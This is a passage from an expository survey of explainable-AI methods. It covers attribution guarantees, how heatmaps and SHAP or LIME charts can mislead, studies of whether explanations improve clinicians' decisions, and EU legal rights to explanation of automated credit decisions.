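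People who need a guarantee can sometimes get one by adding information to the gradient. The gradient of the two-input function at (1, 4) is (3, 1), which isn't enough on its own to predict the effect of larger changes. But the neuron stays active as long as 3·x1 + x2 is above 5, and within that region the gradient is exact. A user who knows this can tell that lowering x1 by 0.5 will lower the output by 1.5, and that this calculation stops working once x1 has fallen by two-thirds. A limit on how quickly the slope can change would also provide a guarantee. For a large network, though, the region may be too small to be useful, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that users may have no way to tell how close to linear a model is around an input.

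Counterfactual explanations can provide a similar guarantee. If a lender reports the closest application that the model would have accepted, the applicant also learns that the model rejects every closer one. Günther and colleagues prove that such explanations are informative even for complex models. In practice, however, the software usually finds a nearby accepted application without guaranteeing that it is the closest, which is uninformative for complex models.

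The most direct repair is to skip the attribution and run the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values of the feature and reporting an effect if any of them changes the output enough. This never raises a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real effect of size ε is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

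where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, a distance of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. If L is 10, it takes 57 runs to reach 90%. The cost rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, with L = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs. For a question about a single feature, then, a few dozen runs can give a more dependable answer than SHAP values, which usually take more runs to compute.

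## How scores become heatmaps, charts and text

Attribution software produces an array of scores that few readers see. For the swan photograph there can be 150,528 scores, and someone has to decide how to turn them into colours. A table row needs only one bar per column, and a text only one shade per word, but these displays also depend on choices of scale, order and colour. These choices can mislead a reader even when every score is correct.

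### From an array to a picture

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a common way to turn scores into a heatmap, taken from the SmoothGrad software. It takes the absolute value of every score, adds up the three colour channels, caps the result at its 99th percentile and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

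In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) list four other ways to combine the channels, which they considered for networks that detect damage in barley grains. Suppose one pixel has scores of 4, −5 and 1 for red, green and blue.

| Way of combining | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | Strong effects that cancel |
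| Largest value | 4 | The negative score |
| Largest absolute value | 5 | The sign, and the other two channels |
| Root mean square | 3.7 | The sign |
| Sum of absolute values (SmoothGrad software) | 10 | The sign, and the cancelling |

A plain sum is the natural choice for contributions because it preserves completeness. A result of 0 then correctly means that the pixel as a whole added nothing. For sensitivities, an absolute value makes more sense because the output does respond to this pixel's colour.

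Whether to keep the sign also depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues note that handwritten digits in a standard dataset are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In ordinary photographs, the gradients are negative for a ball darker than its background and positive for a brighter one, although the network recognises a ball in both cases. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for these photographs.

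*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) warns that dropping the scores' signs can make the maps of two very different networks look alike. It describes two kinds of negative scores. Some lie beside positive ones along an edge, probably because the network detects edges, and add little except clutter. Others cover a whole feature that counts against the predicted class, which a reader should know about. The paper recommends showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if they prove redundant.

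The remaining steps are easier to follow with an example. Suppose six neighbouring pixels, A to F, have these scores after the software adds up each pixel's scores across channels, and 99% of the scores in the whole map have a magnitude of 5 or less.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E | F | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −4 | |
| Take absolute values | 50 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | F counted against the class |
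| Cap at 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | A scored ten times as high as B |
| Divide by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | The size of the scores in units of the output |
| Average with neighbours | 1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 | E scored nothing |

Capping the scores is usually better than leaving them uncapped, even though it seems to discard the most important fact in the list. Without the cap, B would get 0.1 and C 0.08, and both would look almost black next to A. Sundararajan and colleagues measured this effect on a photograph of a fireboat. The uncapped map showed roughly the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, maps from three different attribution methods had to show around 150,000 pixels to cover 80% of the total. Capping the fireboat scores at the 99th percentile made the pixels that held 75%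 of the attribution bright enough to see, but it also made the top 1% indistinguishable from one another.

They also compared capped and uncapped maps for a network that had correctly found severe diabetic eye disease in a retinal photograph. The uncapped map left out many of the small haemorrhages that doctors use for the diagnosis, and both ophthalmologists who saw the maps preferred the capped one because it showed them. Their preference is a good reason to cap, though they were judging whether the map showed what they themselves would look for. A stronger reason is that a map showing only a small fraction of the attribution is a poor report of the scores, whatever the network relied on.

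Smoothing is harder to defend because it can highlight parts of the input that had no influence on the output. In the table, E had no influence but ends up brighter than D was before smoothing. Sundararajan and colleagues use two related image-processing operations, one to fill small holes in the highlighted area and one to remove stray specks. They concede that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, and suggest giving the user a separate control for these operations. Enlarging a coarse map such as Grad-CAM's has an effect similar to smoothing.

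Singla and colleagues also object to multiplying gradients by the input, which they think artificially enhances the picture. They report that many existing methods visibly fail without it. However, the multiplication is part of the formula for methods that estimate contributions.

### Colours and overlays

Rescaling can also put zero in the wrong place. Min-max scaling, a common formula, subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range. If the software keeps the signs in the example and caps the scores at 5, the lowest score is −4 and the range is 9, so the neutral pixel E gets 0.44, near the middle of the colour scale. If F had scored −45, E would get 0.9 and look like strong evidence. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports this problem in maps used to locate objects, where an exceptionally low minimum raised the scaled scores across the whole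 image and the software marked nearly all of it as the object. Dividing the scores by the largest magnitude instead keeps zero at zero.

Heatmaps need a colour key because the colours have no fixed meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues use green for positive scores and red for negative ones, as do Tětková and colleagues. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes Zennit, an attribution library with a scale on which positive scores run from red to yellow, negative scores are blue and zero is black. Many other maps use a rainbow scale called jet, which runs from blue for the lowest scores to red for the highest. When the software has taken absolute values, blue on the jet scale means no influence, not evidence against the class. Zennit stores each heatmap as levels plus a separate palette, so a user can change the colours without recomputing the scores.

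As a last step, most software lays the colours over the photograph, so the result depends on both the photograph and the scores. The code in *Salient ImageNet* (2021) adds the coloured map to the image and divides by the largest value, so a score shown as pure red turns pink over a white pixel and dark red over a black one. An overlay can also hide the detail that a doctor wants to inspect, but showing the map and the photograph side by side makes them harder to match up.

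Published code often combines several of these steps. The overlay function in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) rescales the scores to 0–1, averages the colour channels and separates the values above 75% of the maximum. It blurs these high values, rescales both groups, and gives the high group a weight of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. It then applies the jet colour map and blends the result equally with the photograph. A score just above the cutoff can therefore contribute up to four times as much to the picture as one just below it. This may be a sensible way to draw attention to the main region, but readers can't tell the relative size of two scores from the result.

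### Why a weak map can look strong

Suppose the highest score is 10 in one photograph's map and 0.1 in another's. If the software divides each map by its own maximum, both peaks get a value of 1 and the same bright colour, even though the second map may be little more than numerical noise.

Tětková and colleagues recommend using one scale for a whole set of explanations, with the set's 99th percentile as the top value so that a few outliers don't darken everything else. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) maps where a network detects a concept such as stripes. It instead takes the upper limit of its scale from example images that show the concept and the lower limit from images that don't. A new image without stripes should then stay dark, whereas scaling it separately would always light up some part of it.

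A shared colour scale can also reveal a weakness of the explanation method. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) examines maps made by hiding random cells of an image, as RISE does. If each cell stays visible 90% of the time, irrelevant cells nearly always appear together with the important ones and are credited with some of their effect, so the gap between their scores shrinks. This loss of contrast is obvious on a shared scale, but separate scales hide it by stretching each map's scores across the full range of colours.

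This remedy works only within one method, because different methods produce scores in different units. To combine methods, Tětková and colleagues replace each map's scores with values from a standard bell curve, keeping the pixels in the same rank order, and then average the maps. The average did better than a method picked at random on many of their quality measures. But it can show only relative importance within an image, because a weak map and a strong one get the same set of values.

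### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how display style affects people's judgement of a saliency map. They displayed Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet photographs as a mask showing only the area above a cutoff, as five contour lines, or as a continuous heatmap. Each of the 90 participants saw only one style, with 30 participants per style. Of the 90, 49 came from an online panel and 41 were college students.

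In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map with different cutoffs or colour ranges and selected every version that captured the outlined object well. The number selected measured how readily the participant accepted the map. Zhao and colleagues chose imperfect maps. A third covered at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of their highlighted area fell on it. Another third had the opposite fault, and the rest partly overlapped the object.

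Participants accepted an average of 3.59 versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. This preference for maps that covered too much was strongest with the more detailed displays. Participants accepted an average of 4.24 such maps with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks.

The style of display had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how much a better fit increased participants' acceptance. Zhao and colleagues measured fit by dividing the area shared by the map and the object by the total area they cover. When this ratio rose by 0.1, participants accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant. Fit mattered less with masks, probably because a mask shows all of a highlighted area as equally important, while a faint colour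 lets people discount part of it.

The instructions may explain part of the preference for covering too much, since they asked whether the highlighted area mostly covered the object, mostly stayed on it, and included its most characteristic parts. Two of these three criteria reward coverage. The result still matters for setting a colour scale, because the minimum score displayed was the heatmap setting that most influenced participants' judgements. Lowering this threshold enlarges the coloured area, which can make a map more convincing without making it more faithful. Participants judged only how well a map fit an object, not what the network had used.

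### Reading the charts

Explanations of predictions on tabular data usually appear as bar charts. The SHAP library draws several kinds, including the waterfall plot, which starts at the average output and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the prediction. Red bars push the output up and blue bars push it down, with the largest bar at the top.

In the two-input example, which uses the function max(0, 3·x1 + x2 − 5) at (1, 4) with a baseline of (0, 0), the plot starts at 0, rises by 1 for each input and ends at 2. Either input alone gives an output of 0, but a reader could easily conclude from the plot that it gives 1. The bars are averages, so the levels between them need not be outputs the model ever produces. The bars are ordered by size, not by a sequence of steps in the model.

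A force plot puts the same numbers on a single line. Red segments push from the left and blue segments from the right, and they meet at the prediction. Narrow segments often have no room for a label, so a reader may overlook many small contributions that together outweigh a large one. Readers can also misread the units in both plots. If the explained output is a raw score, a bar of 0.5 doesn't mean 50 percentage points of probability.

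A beeswarm plot covers many predictions. Each feature has a row with one dot per prediction, placed further right the more the feature raised the output. Colour here shows the feature's value, such as a person's income, rather than its score, with red for high values and blue for low ones. A row with red dots on the left and blue dots on the right therefore means that high values went with lower outputs. The vertical spread only keeps the dots from overlapping. The plot usually ranks features by their average absolute score, so a feature that is decisive for only a few people can rank low.

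LIME's bar chart looks similar, but its bars are coefficients of a surrogate and need not add up to the prediction. The bars don't show when the surrogate fits badly, as it did in the two-input example. The chart also lists only the features that LIME selected, so a missing feature may still have influenced the prediction.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a positive SHAP score for income does not establish that a higher income would raise the output. People can easily misread a bar in any of these charts as the effect of changing a feature.

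Highlighted text shades each word by its score. It has the same scaling problem, because a text with only weak scores can still have a brightly coloured word. Long words also get more coloured area than short words with the same score. The most tempting mistake is to read the highlighted words as a phrase. If "not" and "good" are both bright in a film review, the model may have combined them or counted each separately, and the colours are the same either way.

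### When the labels are unreadable

A chart also fails if its labels are unreadable. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) studied SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which people read from right to left. The scores were intact, but Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts, placed the letters in the wrong order and failed to join letters that should connect.

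To measure the damage, they drew 200 feature words per language as chart labels, ran text-recognition software on them, and counted the character changes needed to turn each output back into the original word. The character error rate is this count divided by the length of the original word, so 0 means the software recovered the word perfectly.

| Language | Default, Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Usual workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Usual workaround, 3.11.0 |
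|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The usual workaround, which reorders and reshapes the letters before plotting, failed for Urdu because it substitutes characters that the Urdu font lacks. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed most of the default labels but broke the workaround, because the library now reverses text that the workaround has already reversed. Charts that relied on the workaround would become unreadable after an update, with no error message. Zia and Malik's own software, which draws the labels separately, gave the same low error rates with both versions of Matplotlib. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the recognition software, which made similar mistakes on correctly drawn reference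 labels.

The error rates measure what software can recover, and people may be able to read more. Printing "income" as "emocni" gives an error rate of 1, although a patient reader can work it out. The Hebrew labels had roughly this fault, because Hebrew letters don't join. The Urdu labels were reversed too, but their letters were also disconnected. Correcting the labels doesn't change the layout, so a force plot still runs from left to right.

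### Turning scores into sentences

Some systems have a language model describe the scores in words. Zia and Malik's software gives the model the original text, the predicted label, and the top features in order with their signed scores. It instructs the model to explain these features without changing, reordering or adding any. The model then writes a short account in the reader's language.

Zia and Malik count it as an advantage that the generated text can describe how the surrounding words make a word offensive, which the scores don't show. But the text can invent this description, because their classifiers are linear models that use only single words and pairs of words and cannot follow the meaning of a sentence. Such a description may be a good reading of the post, but it doesn't describe what the classifier did. Zia and Malik have not yet tested whether the generated text is faithful,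 and they advise treating it as a presentation of the scores, not as independent evidence.

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate pipeline. For each prediction, it runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor (which looks for a short if-then rule) and selects one of the three by numerical criteria. It then retrieves relevant passages from a collection of documents, such as medical articles, and has a language model write an explanation for a machine-learning engineer, a specialist in the subject or a layperson. The reader can ask follow-up questions in a chat.

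They tested it on predictions about heart disease and the return of thyroid cancer. LIME's scores predicted changes in the output better than SHAP's, with average errors of 0.30 against 0.36 for heart disease and 0.08 against 0.23 for thyroid cancer. But the explanations based on SHAP got slightly higher satisfaction ratings, 3.9 against 3.7 and 4.1 against 3.9 out of 5. A language model playing the readers gave these ratings, so they are weak evidence about people. The error figures measure the scores that went into the text, not whether the text reported them accurately.

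A program can check whether each feature mentioned in such a text has a score, and whether the text gives the right sign and order. A fixed template, such as "income raised the score by 1.2", makes this check unnecessary. Neither approach can confirm an added reason, such as why a high cholesterol level mattered to the network. The retrieved articles may support the reason medically, but they contain no information about the network.

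A sentence can also match the scores but be false about the model. In the two-input example, "each input contributed 1" correctly reports the Shapley values, but "each input alone would have raised the output by 1" is false. Follow-up questions increase this risk because many are about what would happen if something changed. A chat system should answer these with new runs of the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

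### Interactive displays

Other interactive tools let people explore the scores directly. ViRelAy, which Anders and colleagues developed alongside Zennit, is a web application for browsing the attributions of a whole dataset. Companion software groups similar attributions and places them on a two-dimensional map, where each dot is one image. Selecting a cluster shows its images alongside their heatmaps. This makes it easier to notice when a network relies on the same irrelevant detail in hundreds of images. Someone looking at a single heatmap would probably take this for an oddity. Anders and colleagues used the tools to find systematic biases in ImageNet models.

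*Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset that overlays heatmaps on the user's surroundings. Its camera feeds an object detector, a method related to Grad-CAM produces about four maps per second, and the high-scoring regions appear as red points on the real objects. When the detector looked for a can of beans in a fridge, points also appeared on a similar-looking can of pet food. The user can move or cover an object and watch the detection change. This is a removal test done by hand, and it gives more direct evidence of what the detector relies on than the red points do.

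In one study, 16 people with experience in AI compared this display with heatmaps on prerecorded images, which they also viewed through the headset. They clearly preferred the live display and found it more engaging, but gave it a higher average workload rating (8.0 against 6.2). Ratings of usability and trust did not differ significantly. In an earlier study, Stanescu and colleagues had asked six other users whether to add explanations written by a language model. Four were against it, mainly because of clutter and the risk of invented explanations, and the researchers left the text out.

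## What explanations do for the people who read them

People can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. How an explanation can help depends on who reads it. A developer wants to find faults in a model, a doctor or loan officer has to decide whether to accept a particular prediction, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to correct, contest or change.

### Developers looking for faults

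Heatmaps have been most useful to developers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used relevance propagation to examine an older kind of image classifier, not a deep network, that recognised horses in a well-known collection of photographs. On many of the horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a small line of text naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse once the researchers removed the tag, and it reported a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car. The test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, so the classifier's accuracy did not reveal that it relied on them.

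The heatmap indicated where to look for the fault, and tests with edited pictures proved it was there. A misleading heatmap would have wasted only a few extra runs, but a fault that never shows up in the heatmaps is more dangerous.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would expose spurious signals to someone who didn't know what to look for. They planted artificial signals in training images and made sure that the trained networks relied on them. The explanation methods were ineffective for this purpose, especially when the signal had no clear outline, as with a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a planted signal that the network did not use. Part of the problem is that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network but not which feature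 of that part mattered. If the background is highlighted, the network could be using the blur, the colour or the objects in it.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, reports a study in which 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two written cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three of them from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps clearly showed the fault. In patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic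 accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than auditing a model, and each saw only three biased predictions. Developers who use ViRelAy to browse grouped heatmaps from a whole dataset are much more likely to notice a pattern. Still, the result is strong evidence against relying on doctors to notice, while treating patients, a bias that developers missed.

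### What the explanation adds to the prediction

A doctor who sees a heatmap also sees the prediction it explains, so comparing that doctor with an unaided one cannot separate the heatmap's effect from the prediction's.

The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on what they are compared with. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which separate groups of people did classification tasks with different kinds of help. Seeing an AI's prediction with an explanation raised people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with seeing the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average person who saw an explanation did better than about 70% of people without help, but better than only 54% of people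 who saw just the prediction, where 50% would mean no effect.

Even the estimate of 0.09 is probably too high, because it includes studies with a high risk of bias, where the effect was 0.28. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

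Haag also notes that the comparison group sometimes saw the model's confidence and sometimes only its prediction. The 0.09 therefore does not isolate what an explanation adds to a confidence score. This gap is unfortunate because a confidence score is very easy to display and, if accurate, shows the reader directly when to be careful.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, tested whether 320 lay people and 11 experts could tell if a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Heatmaps were no more effective than similar photographs from the training set. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the network on its own.

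Medical studies report more favourable results, but some of the improvements came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them using attributions. The median study had only ten clinicians. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Nearly all the improvement came when the prediction was added.

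Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used the same three steps with ten clinicians who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The study separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. It doesn't test post hoc methods, though, because the model has a built-in explanation, which compares parts of the scan with scans from its training data.

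A third comparison comes from a *Nature Medicine* study described in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Primary care doctors and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions, some with only a prediction and some with an explanation written by a language model. Such an explanation can be persuasive without describing what produced the diagnosis.

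The table shows how far performance changed from the level that people reached without AI.

| Readers and task | Source | With the prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | Ud Din and colleagues | Accuracy up 5.2 points | Up 6.0 points |
| Ten clinicians, age of a fetus | Nicolson and colleagues | Average error down 7.8 days | Down 9.2 days |
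| 457 clinicians, respiratory failure, unbiased model | Jabbour and colleagues | Accuracy up 2.9 points | Up 4.4 points |
| Primary care doctors, skin lesions | DHInsights | Accuracy up 25.8% | Up 17.7% |

The last two columns do not differ significantly for the neurosurgeons, the ultrasound readers or the primary care doctors. The ultrasound study had only ten readers, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But participants in that study and the neurosurgeons' study always saw the explanation last, so some of the small extra gain may be due to practice.

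Results from live clinical work are even less encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The predictions made no difference either, so the heatmaps may not be the reason for this result.

More detailed explanations don't reliably help. In another study from the review, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases using increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and lowered diagnostic performance, while trust stayed about the same.

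### Trust and over-reliance

Accuracy is only one of the things an explanation can change. Nicolson and colleagues separate trust, which is an attitude towards the model, from reliance, which is how far the model actually moves someone's judgement. They measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220 and the clinician settles on 210, the weight given to the model is 0.5, because the clinician moved halfway toward its estimate. A high weight is good only when the model is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. Reliance therefore counts as appropriate if the clinician followed the model when it was more accurate, or ignored it when it was less accurate.

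Explanations raised the average weight from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, also not significantly. The clinicians became slightly but significantly more confident in their own estimates. Their average error with this help was still 14.3 days, compared with 9.4 for the model alone, so most of them would have done better by following it more often.

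Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's experience, predicted who would improve. This makes it difficult for a hospital to give explanations only to the staff who benefit from them.

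Over-reliance is the more serious risk, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the *HIVE* experiments, which had nearly a thousand participants, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found that explanations encouraged people to believe both correct and incorrect predictions, and did not help them tell which were which very well. The lay people in the skin-lesion study reacted similarly. When the AI was right, the written explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone.

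Some studies can't detect this problem because of the cases they use. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only on cases where the advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the model appears to help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that researchers measure how well people recover from the AI's errors, not just their ratings of confidence and trust.

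Ud Din and colleagues found that 24 of the 33 medical studies that explicitly measured trust reported an increase. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two reported an improvement, two a deterioration, one a mixed result and one no effect. In one of the six, clinicians followed the system in 86% of cases even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that it misclassified. Both improvements came from designs meant to prevent over-reliance, one of which presented contrasting arguments as in a court hearing.

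A model can be confident and wrong, so showing its confidence is only a partial remedy. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which people followed confident but mistaken advice more often when the explanation gave similar examples than when it listed important features or rules. This result is a point in favour of feature attributions.

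### The case for explanations at work

Defenders of explanations can object that most experiments give people no chance to learn how to use them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten studies included any groups that received such feedback.

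Human–AI teams that received explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. Teams that received both did better by 0.30, though the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. This makes sense if people must learn how to interpret explanations. A radiologist who finds out that predictions were usually wrong when the heatmap highlighted the edge of the scan can start to doubt such predictions. Without feedback, the radiologist would take the same heatmap as another reason to believe the model.

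The theory is attractive but has little evidence behind it so far. The favourable figure comes from 24 of the 370 effect sizes, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues added other study characteristics to their analysis, but they call the evidence tentative. Feedback is also scarce where it would matter most. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

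More direct evidence suggests that explanations can help experts judge when to rely on a model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of earlier studies, describes an experiment with both correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the good recommendations and rejecting the bad ones. In the skin-lesion study, doctors were no more accurate with written explanations than with bare predictions, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. That could be useful because a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion or another test. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found a similar pattern in the diagnosis of genetic syndromes. With explanations, confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong, but the results were too uncertain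 to confirm the effect.

Doctors and researchers disagree about whether clinical AI should have to provide explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out the arguments on trust. Supporters ask how patients can entrust their health to a process that nobody can follow. Opponents reply that clinicians need good grounds for believing a system is accurate and reliable, not an explanation of every output. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 cancer experts leaned towards the opponents' view, treating performance and the ability to work on new patients as essential but explainability as only recommended. Innani and colleagues take a middle view, in which explanations matter most early in a system's adoption, for high-stakes decisions and for regulatory review.

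The critics have the better evidence about individual predictions. A trial showing that the system improves diagnoses helps a doctor decide whether to accept a prediction more than a heatmap does. But a trial can't show what the model will do when a hospital buys a new scanner. Engineers who use explanations to look for weaknesses beforehand still have a reason to keep them, because these experiments did not test that use.

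### What the law gives the person affected

A person refused a loan, by contrast, cannot choose whether to accept the prediction, so they need to know enough to contest the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

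European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does. The credit agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the agency cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex.

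Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. Austria's rule, which generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, is incompatible with EU law.

Attribution scores only partly meet these requirements. They can show which data mattered, and a short list of scores is easier to understand than a formula. But the explanation has to concern what the agency "actually applied", so scores that misrepresent the model would presumably fail even if they were clear. The Court of Justice also suggests that it could be enough to tell the person instead how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

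Attribution scores don't show a rejected applicant how much an input must change for approval. Suppose the function in the two-input example, max(0, 3·x1 + x2 − 5), is a credit score and the lender requires at least 3. An applicant at (1, 4) scores 2, and the Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) are 1 and 1. Although these values are equal, raising x1 by 1/3 is enough for approval, while x2 would have to rise by 1. The applicant can't work out either figure from the Shapley values, but the lender can find both by running the model on changed inputs.

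The person affected can hardly check any of this alone. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. Someone could use this material to test whether the stated reasons were the real ones. If the agency objects that some of it is secret or concerns other people, the authority or court has to examine it first. Verification may therefore depend on officials with the time and skill to do it.

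Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring, when they significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when a human made the final decision, whereas the data protection rule covers only fully automated decisions. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to explanation.

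An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028. The right to explanation applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so people will probably get little use out of it before then.

Attributions meet the AI Act's requirements no better than they meet the judgment's. They may identify some of the main elements of a decision, but they don't describe the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the score or ever did. They are a closer match for the American duty to give principal reasons. Those reasons must be specific, there are usually no more than four, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Software can produce such a list by ranking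 the attributions, but the ranking still depends on the baseline, and the applicant can't tell that from a list of four reasons.

Some legal scholars doubt that explanations are the right remedy. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people harmed by a decision mostly want something done about it, and that auditors who test a system's inputs and outputs from outside may protect them better. An audit can find discrimination across thousands of applicants that no single explanation would reveal. But the Austrian customer's case depended on one person's data, and the conflict between her good score and her refusal emerged because she had asked for an explanation.
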